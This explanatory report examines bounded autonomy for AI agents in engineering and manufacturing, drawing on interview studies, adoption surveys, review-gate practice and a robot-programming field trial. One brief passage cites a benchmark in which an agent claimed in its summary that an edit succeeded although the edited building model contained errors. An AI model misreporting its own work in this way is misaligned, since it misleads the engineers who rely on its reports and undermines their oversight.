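# Bounded autonomy for AI agents in engineering and manufacturing

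## Agents, engineering reviews and factory control systems

An AI agent is a language-model system that chooses and uses software tools over several steps to reach a goal. Engineering and manufacturing firms have begun to try agents on office work such as reading requirements, checking drawings and preparing simulations. *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), an MIT interview study, found that most companies do not deploy fully autonomous agents. In the more advanced installations, the agent works within a tightly scoped workflow and people validate its output. The study calls this arrangement bounded autonomy.

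How well that arrangement works depends heavily on the reviews in which engineers accept one another's work and on the control systems that run factory machines, both of which existed long before the agents.

### Three ways to check a drawing

An engineering drawing specifies the shape, dimensions, material and finish of a part for the workshop that makes it, along with the tolerance (permitted error) on each dimension. Somebody checks each drawing before the firm releases it to manufacturing. An engineering manager at a large defence contractor told Edwards and colleagues that engineers there spend significant time on these checks. The rules are well defined, but the work is tedious because it covers every dimension on every drawing.

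Fixed workflow automation runs the same steps in the same order each time. A programmer writes the steps beforehand, such as confirming that the drawing has a part number, confirming that every dimension has a tolerance, and sending the file to an approver. Onshape's *Release Management*, a training page from a design software vendor, describes a similar route. The software generates missing part numbers, the designer picks an approver, the approver gets a notification, and their name appears on the drawing after approval. No step interprets the part, so a hole in the wrong place passes if it has a dimension and a tolerance.

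A copilot responds only when a person asks it a question. For example, an engineer opens a drawing, asks whether the material note agrees with the company standard, reads the reply, and decides what to ask next. The copilot won't check a hole on the drawing unless she asks about it.

An agent starts from a goal, such as listing everything that should stop a drawing from being released. It might read the drawing, fetch the model of the part that bolts onto it, find that the two hole patterns differ by 2 mm, and then search the change history for the revision that moved one of them. It might take different steps on the next drawing, because it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. AllSpice, which makes review software for electronics teams, is developing something close to this for circuit boards. Its agents compare a design with the component makers' data sheets and flag errors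 before the engineers do their own review.

The three differ in whether the programmer picks the next step in advance, the user picks it in conversation, or the model picks it while the work is running. However, Edwards and colleagues note that "agent" has no universally agreed definition. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) apply the word to any software that uses AI models to make decisions and start actions, even if none of those models is a language model.

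### What bounds the autonomy

Under bounded autonomy, an agent chooses its own steps within a narrow task and with fixed permissions. Software outside the model enforces these permissions, which are rights to read, write or execute. The output is then checked, and a person accepts the result and stays accountable for it.

The drawing agent could be limited to comparing drawings of machined parts with the firm's drafting standard and with the mating parts. It would have permission to read drawings, models and the standard, and to write to a comment file, but no account that could alter or release a drawing. When it finished, a conventional program would confirm that every dimension cited in a comment appears on the drawing. This check is modest, but it would catch invented findings. The firm's human checker would then read the comments, look at the drawing herself and sign it, making her responsible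 if the part came out wrong.

If the same agent were also allowed to correct the drawing and release it, it would have full autonomy, because the workshop could cut metal to a drawing that no person had accepted. An assistant that only gives advice has less autonomy than a bounded agent. It might remark that a tolerance looks tight for a lathe, but the engineer still has to do the checking. The bounded agent does the checking and gives the engineer a finished piece of work to accept or send back.

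*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts industrial agents into five levels of capability, from tools that look things up on instruction to systems that revise their own strategies. Bounded autonomy is closest to level 2, where an agent completes a well-defined task without continuous human intervention but needs a person when a situation falls outside the predefined scope. The match is approximate because level 2 does not require anyone to accept each result.

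### From requirement to finished part

An aluminium bracket that has to hold a pump, for example, begins as a few lines in a requirements document that give the load, the space available, the temperature range and the bolt pattern. Such documents run from 50 to 1,000 pages, according to the defence contractor's engineering manager, and engineers compare the requirements in a matrix to see how a mechanical choice affects the electrical design, the battery and the software.

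A designer then draws the bracket as a three-dimensional model in computer-aided design (CAD) software. An analyst uses simulation software, often called computer-aided engineering (CAE) software, to find out whether the bracket will bend, crack or overheat. The analyst must first divide the model's shape into a mesh of small elements for which the software can solve the equations. A thermal analyst may need a different mesh from a structural analyst. A NASA engineer told Edwards and colleagues that people had spent a week making a mesh, "so you don't want to change anything."

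Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software turns a part's finished shape into instructions for a machine tool. Someone has to choose the order of the cuts, the tools, the speeds and where to clamp the part, and make sure the cutter can reach every surface without hitting a clamp. Edwards and colleagues count the step from CAD to CAM among the most critical gaps in automating mechanical work because it depends on years of machining experience, much of it in handwritten notes or not written down at all.

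Three further systems hold the records around the part:

- Product-lifecycle management (PLM) software keeps the models, drawings and parts lists, with their versions and approvals.
- Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software handles orders, stock, purchasing and cost.
- A manufacturing execution system (MES) tells the factory which job to run on which machine and tracks its progress.

In the survey by Ren and colleagues, design agents work mainly with CAD, simulation and PLM, management agents with ERP, and manufacturing agents with the MES.

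In practice, many links in this chain are missing. Engineers told Edwards and colleagues that PDF drawings do not update automatically when an approved change goes into the CAD model, and that purchase orders, models and quality specifications for the same physical object often share no identifier. An agent with access only to the PDF could therefore correctly check a design that the firm has already replaced.

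### The usual review gates

A review gate is a point that work may not pass until named people have accepted it. Aerospace and defence organisations have documented their gates in the most detail. *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's rules for systems engineering, sets out what a project must bring to each review and demonstrate there. NASA expects projects to tailor the criteria to their size and complexity.

The first gate that matters for the bracket is the preliminary design review. The project has to show that its preliminary design meets the requirements at acceptable risk, within cost and schedule. Passing gives the project the basis for detailed design. At the critical design review, the project has to show that the design is mature enough for full-scale fabrication, assembly and test. By this stage, NASA expects tests of material properties and analyses of loads, stress and fracture to be complete.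 Mistakes missed at this review are expensive because fabrication comes next.

A test readiness review is smaller and covers one planned test or series of tests. It establishes that the test article, facility, staff and procedures are ready. Its entrance criteria include a designated test director and released documents that record the hardware and software as built, so that the test report describes the version actually tested. US defence programmes hold the same reviews. The Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* also includes a production readiness review, which determines whether the design is ready for production and whether the developer has planned production adequately.

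NASA ties its life-cycle reviews to the maturity of the work rather than to calendar dates. A review is complete only after the parties have agreed how to deal with every discrepancy and request for action, the board has distributed its report, and the official with decision authority has signed a memo. The design then becomes a baseline, an agreed version that people may change only through a formal approval process. Under NASA's guidance on configuration management, the preliminary review typically fixes the requirements for each item the project will develop, and the critical review fixes the detailed description from which the factory will build.

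Drawing release is a smaller gate, but firms pass through it far more often. *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a US military handbook, defines engineering release as the action that makes a document available for its intended use and puts it under change control. AFMC's *Engineering Document Release Record* (2015), a form of the US Air Force's Materiel Command, has six mandatory signature lines: draftsman, checker, project manager, engineering approval, Air Force authentication and Air Force release. It also has optional lines for specialists in materials, corrosion or system safety. The enterprise software described in IFS's *Release Part Revision* blocks the release of a part until the approval routing is complete. It also blocks changes to the part after release, so any change needs a new revision.

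Requests for such changes go to a change board, which NASA calls a configuration control board. A person with authority over changes to the project chairs it, and each member can make commitments for the team they represent. The board distinguishes between major and minor changes. A change is major if, for example, it affects safety, cost or compatibility with neighbouring products, or requires refitting products already delivered. A minor change corrects the documents without affecting whether parts remain interchangeable. Moving the bracket's bolt holes by 2 mm takes a few seconds in CAD but could well be a major change.

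### The layers of a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue model, which groups the plant's computers and devices into levels, from the business network down to the machinery. The levels below follow the version in the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC. The last column shows what a wrong output can do at each level.

| Level | What is there | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5: business networks | ERP and other office systems | Produces a wrong order, report or plan, which stays on paper until somebody acts on it |
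| 3: site-wide supervision | MES; historians, which store machine readings over time | Sends the wrong job or instruction to the floor; moves a machine only if the system loads settings without an operator |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems (SCADA) and operator screens | Can change the setpoint, the target value that a running process tries to hold |
| 1: local control | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | Starts, stops or moves equipment |
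| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Acts on the process directly, or feeds a false reading to every level above |

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs in a fixed cycle. Engineers need it to be deterministic, meaning that the same input and internal state must give the same output within a known maximum time. Its program includes interlocks, which block an action while a dangerous condition holds, for example by preventing a motor from starting while a guard is open.

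Where a failure could injure someone, engineers often put the protective logic in a separate safety controller, built to a required reliability. An error in that controller may not make the machine move when it occurs, but it removes the protection, and someone can be hurt later when they open the guard and the machine keeps running.

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, and predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. TechTarget, a trade publication, likewise describes the present role of industrial agents as coordination more than control: which technician to send, which spare part to order, and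 when a person should look at a recommendation. Ren and colleagues include agents that send requests to equipment, but in their architecture the machine's own control logic and interlocks still apply to every request.

The level at which an agent works, whether in the office or on the factory floor, is only a rough guide to the danger its errors pose. It matters more whether a person or a machine acts next on what the agent produces. An error in a CAM program is harmless while the program stays on an engineer's computer. Once an operator loads it, the machine tool follows it, and a wrong tool length can drive the cutter into a clamp. An agent that reads vibration data from the plant floor may be badly wrong without any physical effect until a planner postpones a bearing replacement because of its report.

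## What interviews and surveys show about current use

### How many manufacturers use AI at all

The official figures for 2026 count firms that use AI of any kind, so they are an upper limit on the share that use agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of American businesses using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same survey, gives a figure of 18%. This rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI much more than small ones.

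AI adoption in manufacturing is below the national average, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Census*, a trade-press report on US Census Bureau data. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts adoption in the information sector at 39.7% in early May, about twice the national rate of 19.8%.

*AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, published by the software vendor Digit, reports that the share of US manufacturers using AI rose from 1.8% in September 2023 to 13.9% in February 2026. The figures apparently come from the Census survey. Part of the rise may come from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A manufacturer that used AI just to write job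 adverts would answer yes only to the new question.

Surveys by companies that sell to manufacturers give far higher numbers. Industry Today's *Tech Survey Reveals 94% AI Adoption Among Manufacturers* reports a survey by Rootstock, an enterprise software vendor. Deloitte, a consultancy, surveyed more than 140 manufacturers for 2026 and found that 84% already get measurable value from AI, although they had scaled up only 20% of their use cases. The gap between 94% and 13.9% is too wide for differences in survey dates to explain. A vendor's survey probably reaches firms already interested in software, and "adoption" can mean a single licence. The official numbers deserve more weight as estimates of the share of manufacturers using AI.

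Banque de France (2026) has surveyed French firms, including manufacturers. The G7 central banks are working to make their AI surveys comparable, and a study of Germany, Spain, France and Italy is due by the end of 2026. However, a headline adoption rate doesn't distinguish a firm whose sales staff draft emails with a chatbot from one whose agent checks drawings, so researchers have had to ask firms how much freedom they give their agents.

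### Thirty-three interviews at 28 organisations

Edwards and colleagues interviewed people from four groups, chosen to include those who use the tools and those who sell them.

| Group | Organisations | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Large enterprises | 6 | NASA, the energy equipment maker GE Vernova, a chip maker, a defence contractor, a defence technology company and a research centre for national security space programmes |
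| Small and medium firms | 14 | Mostly defence, space and electronics suppliers; also firms in 3D printing, road inspection, industrial inspection and pharmaceutical robotics |
| AI developers | 5 | LangChain, C3 AI, Synera, AllSpice and a developer of compact AI models |
| Design-software vendors | 3 | Autodesk, PTC and Siemens |

The researchers first looked for organisations active in engineering design, manufacturing or AI development. In those organisations, they sought people who led technical decisions, did work that AI was likely to affect, or had already experimented with AI. They sent invitations through professional networks, conferences and industry partnerships, and some interviewees referred them to colleagues or to other firms. The people they reached ranged from chief executives and heads of AI to junior engineers.

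At least two researchers conducted each interview. Most interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, though some at conferences took 10 to 15, and one chief technology officer answered by email. The questions were open-ended and differed between the groups, with follow-ups suited to each person's field. The researchers promised confidentiality unless a company agreed to be named.

The researchers read the transcripts in full, clustered recurring ideas, and counted an idea as a theme if it appeared in more than one of the four groups. When they disagreed, they went back to the transcripts and talked until they agreed. They also included sceptical organisations and cases where a firm had decided against AI, which makes the study more useful than a collection of success stories.

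### The work engineers would hand over

Interviewees most readily named repetitive, high-volume tasks with a clear right answer. A manufacturing engineer at a small electronics company described typing component descriptions into the ERP system and comparing each new revision of a design with the old one, where a missed change can cause real trouble in production. Four of the five contract manufacturers in the study had already written their own scripts for such tasks, but some struggled to maintain them. At one firm, the person who wrote them had left years earlier and few notes remained. An agent would therefore often be an alternative to a conventional script, and firms without a software engineer might value it mainly because it needs less upkeep.

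The interview guide may have made this finding more prominent, because interviewers were instructed to ask manufacturing firms about their typical workflow and whether it included any repetitive tasks. People asked this will name some. Their answers show that such tasks exist and that engineers dislike them, but they are weaker evidence that AI does best on these tasks.

The second kind of work involves gathering and condensing large amounts of information. A NASA engineer said that on one sample project, writing and reviewing documents, checking compliance and generating reports had taken a quarter of the working time. In the list of key takeaways, this becomes "some engineers" spending 25% of their working hours on data-intensive tasks, a broader claim than the quotation supports. In a proof of concept with three examples, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried using AI to write instructions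 for building, assembling and testing new hardware.

Orchestration, the third kind, means carrying a job through several tools in sequence. When a manufacturer asks a supplier for a quotation, the supplier has to configure the part, check that it can make it, work out the cost and reply. An engineer at an AI developer told Edwards and colleagues that agents are beginning to coordinate this sequence. The paper's abstract says the higher-value gains from agents come from orchestration, but the evidence is weaker than for the other two kinds. Both interviewees quoted on orchestration work for AI companies, and the one from LangChain gave examples from private equity and consulting. No manufacturer in that part of the study describes an orchestrating agent that it runs itself.

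Much of the evidence on tasks concerns what people would like to automate. The study often describes a task as "ripe" for AI, and the interviews covered both AI systems that are not agents and visions of future agents. The tools already in daily use are more modest. Saunders Electronics, a contract manufacturer, trusts automatic optimisation of its machine programs in production. The road inspection company Cyvl uses models to assess damage to roads. More than 6,000 people have signed up for ChatGSFC, an internal language model at NASA. None of these is clearly an agent that chooses its own steps. The study is therefore a good guide to where engineers would welcome agents, but it includes only a handful of working examples of bounded autonomy.

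AI has an advisory role in safety-critical work. The director of structural dynamics at a large aerospace company said that engineers apply their own judgement to AI's suggestions. His team adjusts computer models by hand until they match test data, though he has tried automated methods to get a starting point. In validation work, AI can compare results and flag possible problems, but experienced engineers decide whether to accept them. Interviewees linked how much freedom AI should have to how serious a mistake would be. An engineer at Cyvl was relaxed about errors in grading a pothole because the repair takes similar effort whatever the grade. Several aerospace engineers also expected existing design reviews to catch an agent's mistakes. Engineers in many firms were uneasy about software that can answer the same question differently on different days.

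### What gets in the way

Data was the most common complaint. An engineer at a large enterprise interviewed 22 of its specialists and found 26 separate data sources, including personal hard drives, shared folders and custom databases. Finding an old design could take weeks or months because it often meant finding the person who had made it, which one engineer called "people archaeology". An agent searching the same archive would have the same problem, and it couldn't ask colleagues in person. Sinequa, which sells enterprise search software and so has an interest in the result, reports that 32.3% of manufacturing leaders cite data silos.

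Export controls rule out many products before anyone tests them. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict who may see technical data on US defence items, and most of the strongest models run on their vendors' servers. The head of manufacturing at an American defence technology company said the firm almost always looks for tools it can run on its own premises. An engineering manager at a large defence contractor described removable drives kept in a safe and computers with no outside connection. Firms also guard commercial secrets. An AI developer said that BMW does not want its parts on the same machine as Volkswagen's.

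Old software also limits what agents can do. An agent works most reliably through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program operate another. Many engineering tools offer important functions only through menus and mouse clicks, and some cannot run without opening their windows on a screen. Suppliers are even harder for an agent to reach. "There's no API for machine shops," a NASA engineer said. Some companies write a plug-in for each software tool, but this takes a lot of work and often gives access to only some of the tool's functions.

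Edwards and colleagues conclude that these conditions hold back adoption more than model capability does. That is plausible for document work but less plausible for geometry, where they report that current models cannot reliably tell whether a part will clear its neighbour during assembly. A firm with clean data and modern interfaces would still have that problem. The paper dates from March 2026 and does not say when the interviews took place, so some complaints about models may already be out of date. The complaints about filing and old software will probably remain accurate for longer.

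### How far the interviews can be trusted

Going by the study's descriptions, 15 of the 20 engineering and manufacturing organisations in the sample work in aerospace, defence or electronics. None is a carmaker, a chemical producer or a food processor, although some of the software vendors serve such firms. This skew matters most for the findings about security, because export control may not be the main difficulty for manufacturers in other industries. An employee of a defence start-up said that the company could not use ChatGPT for its work, but ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* reports that such bans were rare among the German firms surveyed in May 2026.

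The recruitment method also skews the sample. People who answer an invitation from MIT to talk about AI are likely to have opinions about it, and the people they recommend may share those opinions. Eight of the 28 organisations sell AI or design software. Their staff know the technical obstacles well but have products to promote, and they supply many of the study's descriptions of agents in use.

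The interviews record opinions and practice. Edwards and colleagues did not measure how often an agent missed a wrong dimension, how long a person took to check its output, or what happened when anyone connected an agent to running machinery. They state that the study does not estimate how common a practice is or what effects AI has. In one takeaway, they nevertheless claim that organisations that align AI governance with their existing reviews achieve "higher adoption and safer outcomes", although they measured neither.

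The study provides good evidence that certain practices and obstacles exist. For example, a machining company's chief executive and a NASA engineer both complained about scattered data, so the problem extends beyond a single organization. But 33 interviews are not enough to determine whether it affects 40% of manufacturers or 90%.

### The same pattern outside engineering

A larger study of agents in other industries found similarly tight limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems between April and November 2025. From 306 valid responses, the researchers selected 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 whose builders answered a question about steps, 68% run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five.

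These numbers do not apply directly to engineering, because one step might be a database query that takes a second or a simulation that runs all night. A limit of 10 steps is therefore a poor measure of how much work the agent does before someone looks at it. The finding that most builders bring a person in early is more useful.

In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent follows a workflow its developers set in advance. One agent that handles insurance claims always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and chooses only how to complete each step. This is closer to fixed automation than to an agent that decides for itself which drawings to open. Only one of the 20 agents explores without a set path. It moves software to a new version of Spark, a data-processing system, and works in an isolated copy where automated tests check its changes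 before they reach the real system.

The 20 cases cover business operations such as insurance and human resources, communication services, scientific research, and the running of software systems. None describes factory work. The closest to manufacturing are a communication service for the automotive industry and a tool that analyses the safety and regulation of materials. In the survey, technology accounts for 48% of the deployed systems, finance and banking for 44% and corporate services for 42%, with some systems in more than one category. Automotive, construction and paint were each mentioned once.

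The sampling has much the same weakness as the MIT study's. Pan and colleagues began the interviews with large technology companies in their own network and expanded from there. Most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. The survey was advertised at an agent conference, a meetup and an online course, and on social media. Pan and colleagues present their results as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

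Software delivery is a useful comparison because it lacks many of the obstacles that engineers complain about. A delivery pipeline is a chain of programs that builds, tests and releases each change to a piece of software. The files are machine-readable, the tools have interfaces, and automated tests can reject a bad change within minutes. Even so, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) found in *From Assistance to Agency* that bounded autonomy is the dominant arrangement. Repairnator, an early research system, detects failed builds, writes a possible repair and submits it for a person to review. Several vendors sell products that do much the same.

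Barnes and colleagues distinguish between work inside the pipeline, such as writing a repair or rerunning a test, and changes to the pipeline's own rules, such as who must approve a release. No system they examined lets an agent change the rules without human approval. The engineering equivalent is an agent that may propose a change to a drawing but may not decide who signs it. They chose representative examples rather than conducting a systematic review, and relied partly on vendors' documentation, which they acknowledge may be incomplete or biased by marketing. The paper is therefore better evidence of how vendors design and present their products than of how customers configure them.

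### Do limits make agents work better?

Firms in very different fields all restrict their agents. This may mean that restricted agents work better, and some evidence supports that. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they deliberately give up some capability to keep their systems reliable. When the researchers added prototypes and research systems to the survey results, the number of steps before human intervention rose, as one would expect if teams tighten the limits once real users depend on the output.

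However, the survey compared different systems at one time and did not follow any system from prototype to production. It also focused on agents that had reached a pilot. The main results therefore omit any loosely controlled agent that a firm abandoned because it kept making mistakes, as well as any agent whose limits were so tight that nobody found it useful. Without these failures for comparison, the results can't show which limits helped.

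Firms may also restrict agents out of caution, before they have any experience with them. For *Agentic Business Process Management*, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in managing and automating business processes. The specialists recommended human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions in high-risk situations, and a gradual start with simple tasks, but none of them reported practical experience with agents of this kind. Their advice may well be sound, but it can't be based on having seen restricted agents outperform freer ones.

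Liability could produce the same pattern. Engineers have to be able to defend their work to regulators, insurers and courts, as several interviewees told Edwards and colleagues. A firm might therefore require its human checker's signature even if an agent missed fewer drafting errors than the checker did, because someone has to answer for the drawing if the part fails. The signature would then serve to assign responsibility and would not be evidence that the agent needed supervision.

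A third possible explanation for agents' limited autonomy is missing interfaces. An agent that cannot operate the PLM system cannot release a drawing, even if the firm trusts its judgement. Five of the 20 teams in the case studies by Pan and colleagues reported that connecting to older systems, with their existing security and compliance requirements, had reduced what the agent could do or where they could use it. But missing interfaces cannot be the whole explanation, because companies still leave approval to people in software pipelines, where nearly everything can be automated. Teams also cap the number of steps an agent can take in order to keep response times down.

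Few of the builders in these studies can settle the question. Only 39% of those who answered had compared their deployed agent with an alternative such as existing software or human work, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers. Barnes and colleagues similarly say that in software delivery, a lack of evaluation methods prevents anyone from systematically testing other designs. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give the same agent the same tasks under tight and loose limits, then compare the errors in its output and the time people spent finding them.

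A firm can still have good reasons to start with a tightly limited agent. If an error in a drawing could ruin a batch of parts, it makes sense to have someone check the agent's work until the firm knows how often it is wrong. But the firm should know which limits it chose and which come from its software. If an agent can't release drawings simply because the PLM system lacks a suitable interface, the vendor's next update could remove that limit before anyone at the firm has decided the agent is ready.

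## Choosing a task for the agent

When Edwards and colleagues asked engineers what they would hand over, the answers were kinds of work: repetitive jobs, gathering information, and carrying a job through several tools. A firm has to choose a particular task, and plenty of repetitive jobs are poor choices. A task suits a bounded agent if it passes five tests:

- It recurs often enough to repay the cost of setting up the agent.
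- Its inputs are complete, and software can read them.
- People can recognise a correct result without taking the agent's word for it.
- Checking the result takes less time than doing the work by hand.
- Someone can reverse an error before it reaches a machine.

### What the tests rule out

Setting up an agent takes about as much work for ten uses as for a thousand, because either way someone has to write its instructions, connect it to the files and test it on old cases. This favours tasks that recur often, but such tasks may have a remedy that takes less work than an agent. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber agencies from several countries advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. For example, if two departments type the same parts list into two systems,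 one department could stop doing so.

A conventional script may also be enough. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) tested a language model on small changes to robot programs and acknowledged that a conventional program could make the same changes, perhaps more reliably. They still saw reasons to use a model where a firm has nobody who can write such a program, or where old files differ from the current standard in many small ways.

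Unreadable inputs are common. An engineer at a contract manufacturer told Edwards and colleagues that many customers scan old PDFs of their parts lists, so the firm has to retype them. An agent might be able to read the scan, but if it misreads one digit of a part number, the result still looks like any other part number. Missing inputs are harder to spot because experienced engineers fill the gaps from memory. One way to find them is to ask whether a competent engineer from another firm could do the job from the files alone.

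The third test matters because an agent's own report of success is poor evidence. *BIM-Edit* (2026), a benchmark in which language models edit digital models of buildings, includes cases where the agent reported a successful edit in its summary but the edited building model contained errors. The evidence has to come from another source, such as a compiler, a simulation or an engineer who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The task "Suggest a better bracket" fails this test if two good engineers would disagree about the answer.

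Checking can use up most of the time that an agent saves. *GDPval* (2025) compares the quality, speed and cost of work by AI models and human experts. OpenAI announced the benchmark with the claim that models could do its tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, according to *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. When an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures, the speedup for GPT-5 is only 1.12 to 1.39 times. Lijo calculates that review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if the model never made a mistake.

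The last test depends on whether a person or a machine acts next on the agent's output. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents in steps and limit them to low-risk tasks. A task that is low-risk in one firm may not be in another if the second firm's software sends the output straight to the machine.

### The trial at AKE

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) tested an agent on the ordinary work of AKE Technologies, which builds robotic automation for other manufacturers. AKE's engineers write programs in RAPID, a language for ABB robots. Much of a program consists of movement routines, which take the robot arm from one position to another. The engineers usually adapt code from earlier projects and watch the result in RobotStudio, ABB's simulation software.

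AKE doesn't allow cloud models because its customers' code is confidential. The researchers therefore ran GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model (one that anyone may download and run), on AKE's own server, which has a single graphics processor. The engineers used it through Claude Code, a program that lets a model read files, write code and run commands.

The head of robot programming took six types of task from real projects, each estimated to take 30 to 60 minutes. Four engineers with seven to 14 years of RobotStudio experience worked on them on two days eight weeks apart. On the first day, two engineers did three of the tasks with the agent in the morning and the other three without it in the afternoon. The other two used the agent only in the afternoon. On the second day, the groups swapped and everyone received new versions of the tasks.

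In this crossover design, each engineer does each type of task once with the agent and once without it, so differences in skill between people matter less. One engineer missed the second day, which left 24 solutions from the first day and 18 from the second.

The agent also changed between the two days. At first it had three prepared sets of instructions, for renaming, shifting and reversing movements, but the engineers had to call these up themselves and did so only once. For the second day, the researchers gave the agent the RAPID manual, the task descriptions and a file of coding rules, which it used automatically.

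The table lists every attempt. A time equal to the limit means the engineer ran out of time. The head of programming rated functionality, which is whether the robot did what the task required, from 1 (not met) to 5. A 3 means the work met AKE's expectations of an experienced engineer.

| Task | Limit (min) | Minutes with agent | Minutes without | Functionality with agent | Functionality without |
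|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and adapt existing routines | 60 | 60, 60, 60 | 38, 42, 18, 33 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Document a program | 30 | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Find and fix eight planted errors | 30 | 27, 30, 30 | 24, 26, 13, 17 | not rated | not rated |
| Reverse a path | 30 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 14, 26, 30 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Generate routines between many positions | 45 | 20, 38, 15, 45 | 18, 23, 15 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 2 |
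| Stack batteries | 45 | 45, 45, 45, 45 | 44, 45, 45 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |

Over the two days, the engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The daily results are below, with the average ratings and the number of times the code broke AKE's programming rules.

| | Day 1, agent | Day 1, no agent | Day 2, agent | Day 2, no agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished in time | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
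| Functionality | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Code quality | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Readability | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Rule violations | 25 | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Solutions without a violation | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 7 |

One person gave all the ratings and knew which solutions came from the agent, so his opinion of AI could have biased them in either direction. The count of rule violations is more objective because a program produced it. The agent also improved most on this measure, and Fares and Herbold attribute that at least partly to the manual they had added. However, 8 of the 15 violations made without the agent on the second day came from one engineer's solution to one task, so the near-tie that day is weak evidence of how the agent compares with a typical engineer.

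The agent did not help with debugging either. On the first day, engineers using it left seven logic errors and two syntax errors, while those working without it left five logic errors and no syntax errors. On the second day, both engineers without the agent fixed every error, but the one with it fixed only the syntax errors and left all six logic errors.

### Why one repetitive task went well and another badly

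The agent did best at generating routines between many positions. The engineer gets a set of coordinates and has to write one routine in each direction between every pair of positions. For *n* positions, this takes *n*(*n* − 1) routines, so six positions need 30. Each routine is simple, but a person typing all of them will probably make a mistake. All four solutions written with the agent met expectations for functionality and code quality.

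Fares and Herbold describe this task as the exception to their finding that the agent did not raise productivity, but the times only weakly support this. Engineers took 20, 38, 15 and 45 minutes with the agent, and 18, 23 and 15 minutes without it. One engineer was three minutes faster with the agent than he had been without it eight weeks earlier, on a different version of the task. The result is better evidence that the agent can do this work acceptably than that it saves time.

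Copying and adapting existing routines is also repetitive, and AKE does it on most projects. The engineer copies a routine, renames some variables and calls the new routine at the right places in the program. All three engineers who used the agent for this task ran out of time after an hour, and none of their solutions met the functionality criterion. Every engineer who worked without the agent finished within 42 minutes and met expectations.

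The difference is probably how much of the correct answer an engineer can put into the request. When the agent generates routines, the coordinates and one pattern determine nearly everything, and there is no existing code to damage. When it adapts routines, it has to work out from the rest of the program which names to change, which to keep, and where each call belongs. On the first day, the engineers gave it no reference code from the project to show this. Mistakes in adapted routines are also harder to spot, because the new code should look almost the same as the old.

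A repetitive task is therefore not necessarily suitable for an agent. Fares and Herbold conclude that an agent is most useful when engineers can specify exactly what they want and the remaining work is mostly writing code. It also helps to consider how much existing material the task must leave unchanged, because the agent can damage any of it.

The poor result surprised the researchers because their laboratory study had gone well. Fares and Herbold had given an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, single routines from AKE's past projects with one clearly stated change to make. They reported accuracy of about 99% for changing a value or name, 92% for adding a shifted position and 77% to 84% for reversing a routine, depending on the task and the language of the prompt. But they generated ten answers to each request and counted the request as a success if at least one answer was correct. With English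 prompts, all ten answers were correct for 74% of the value changes and only 40% of the shifted positions. Generating several answers works when a checking program can pick out the good one. In the field trial, an engineer had to make many such changes fit together in one program.

### Other reasons the agent may have failed

The model may have been too weak. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested GPT-OSS 120B and 18 other models. They asked each model to edit a document and then, in a separate session, to undo the edit, so a perfect model would return the original. GPT-OSS 120B scored 73.1% for similarity to the original after two edits and 19.2% after 20. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% and 80.9%.

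The documents in that test ranged from accounting ledgers to music notation and did not include robot programs. Most models handled Python code almost perfectly, so the averages may be too pessimistic for code in general. RAPID is much rarer than Python, though, and the models' training data probably contains little of it. At AKE, the researchers informally tried several other open-weight models before the trial and found that GPT-OSS 120B worked best for these tasks. A firm that is allowed to send its code to a stronger hosted model could well get better results.

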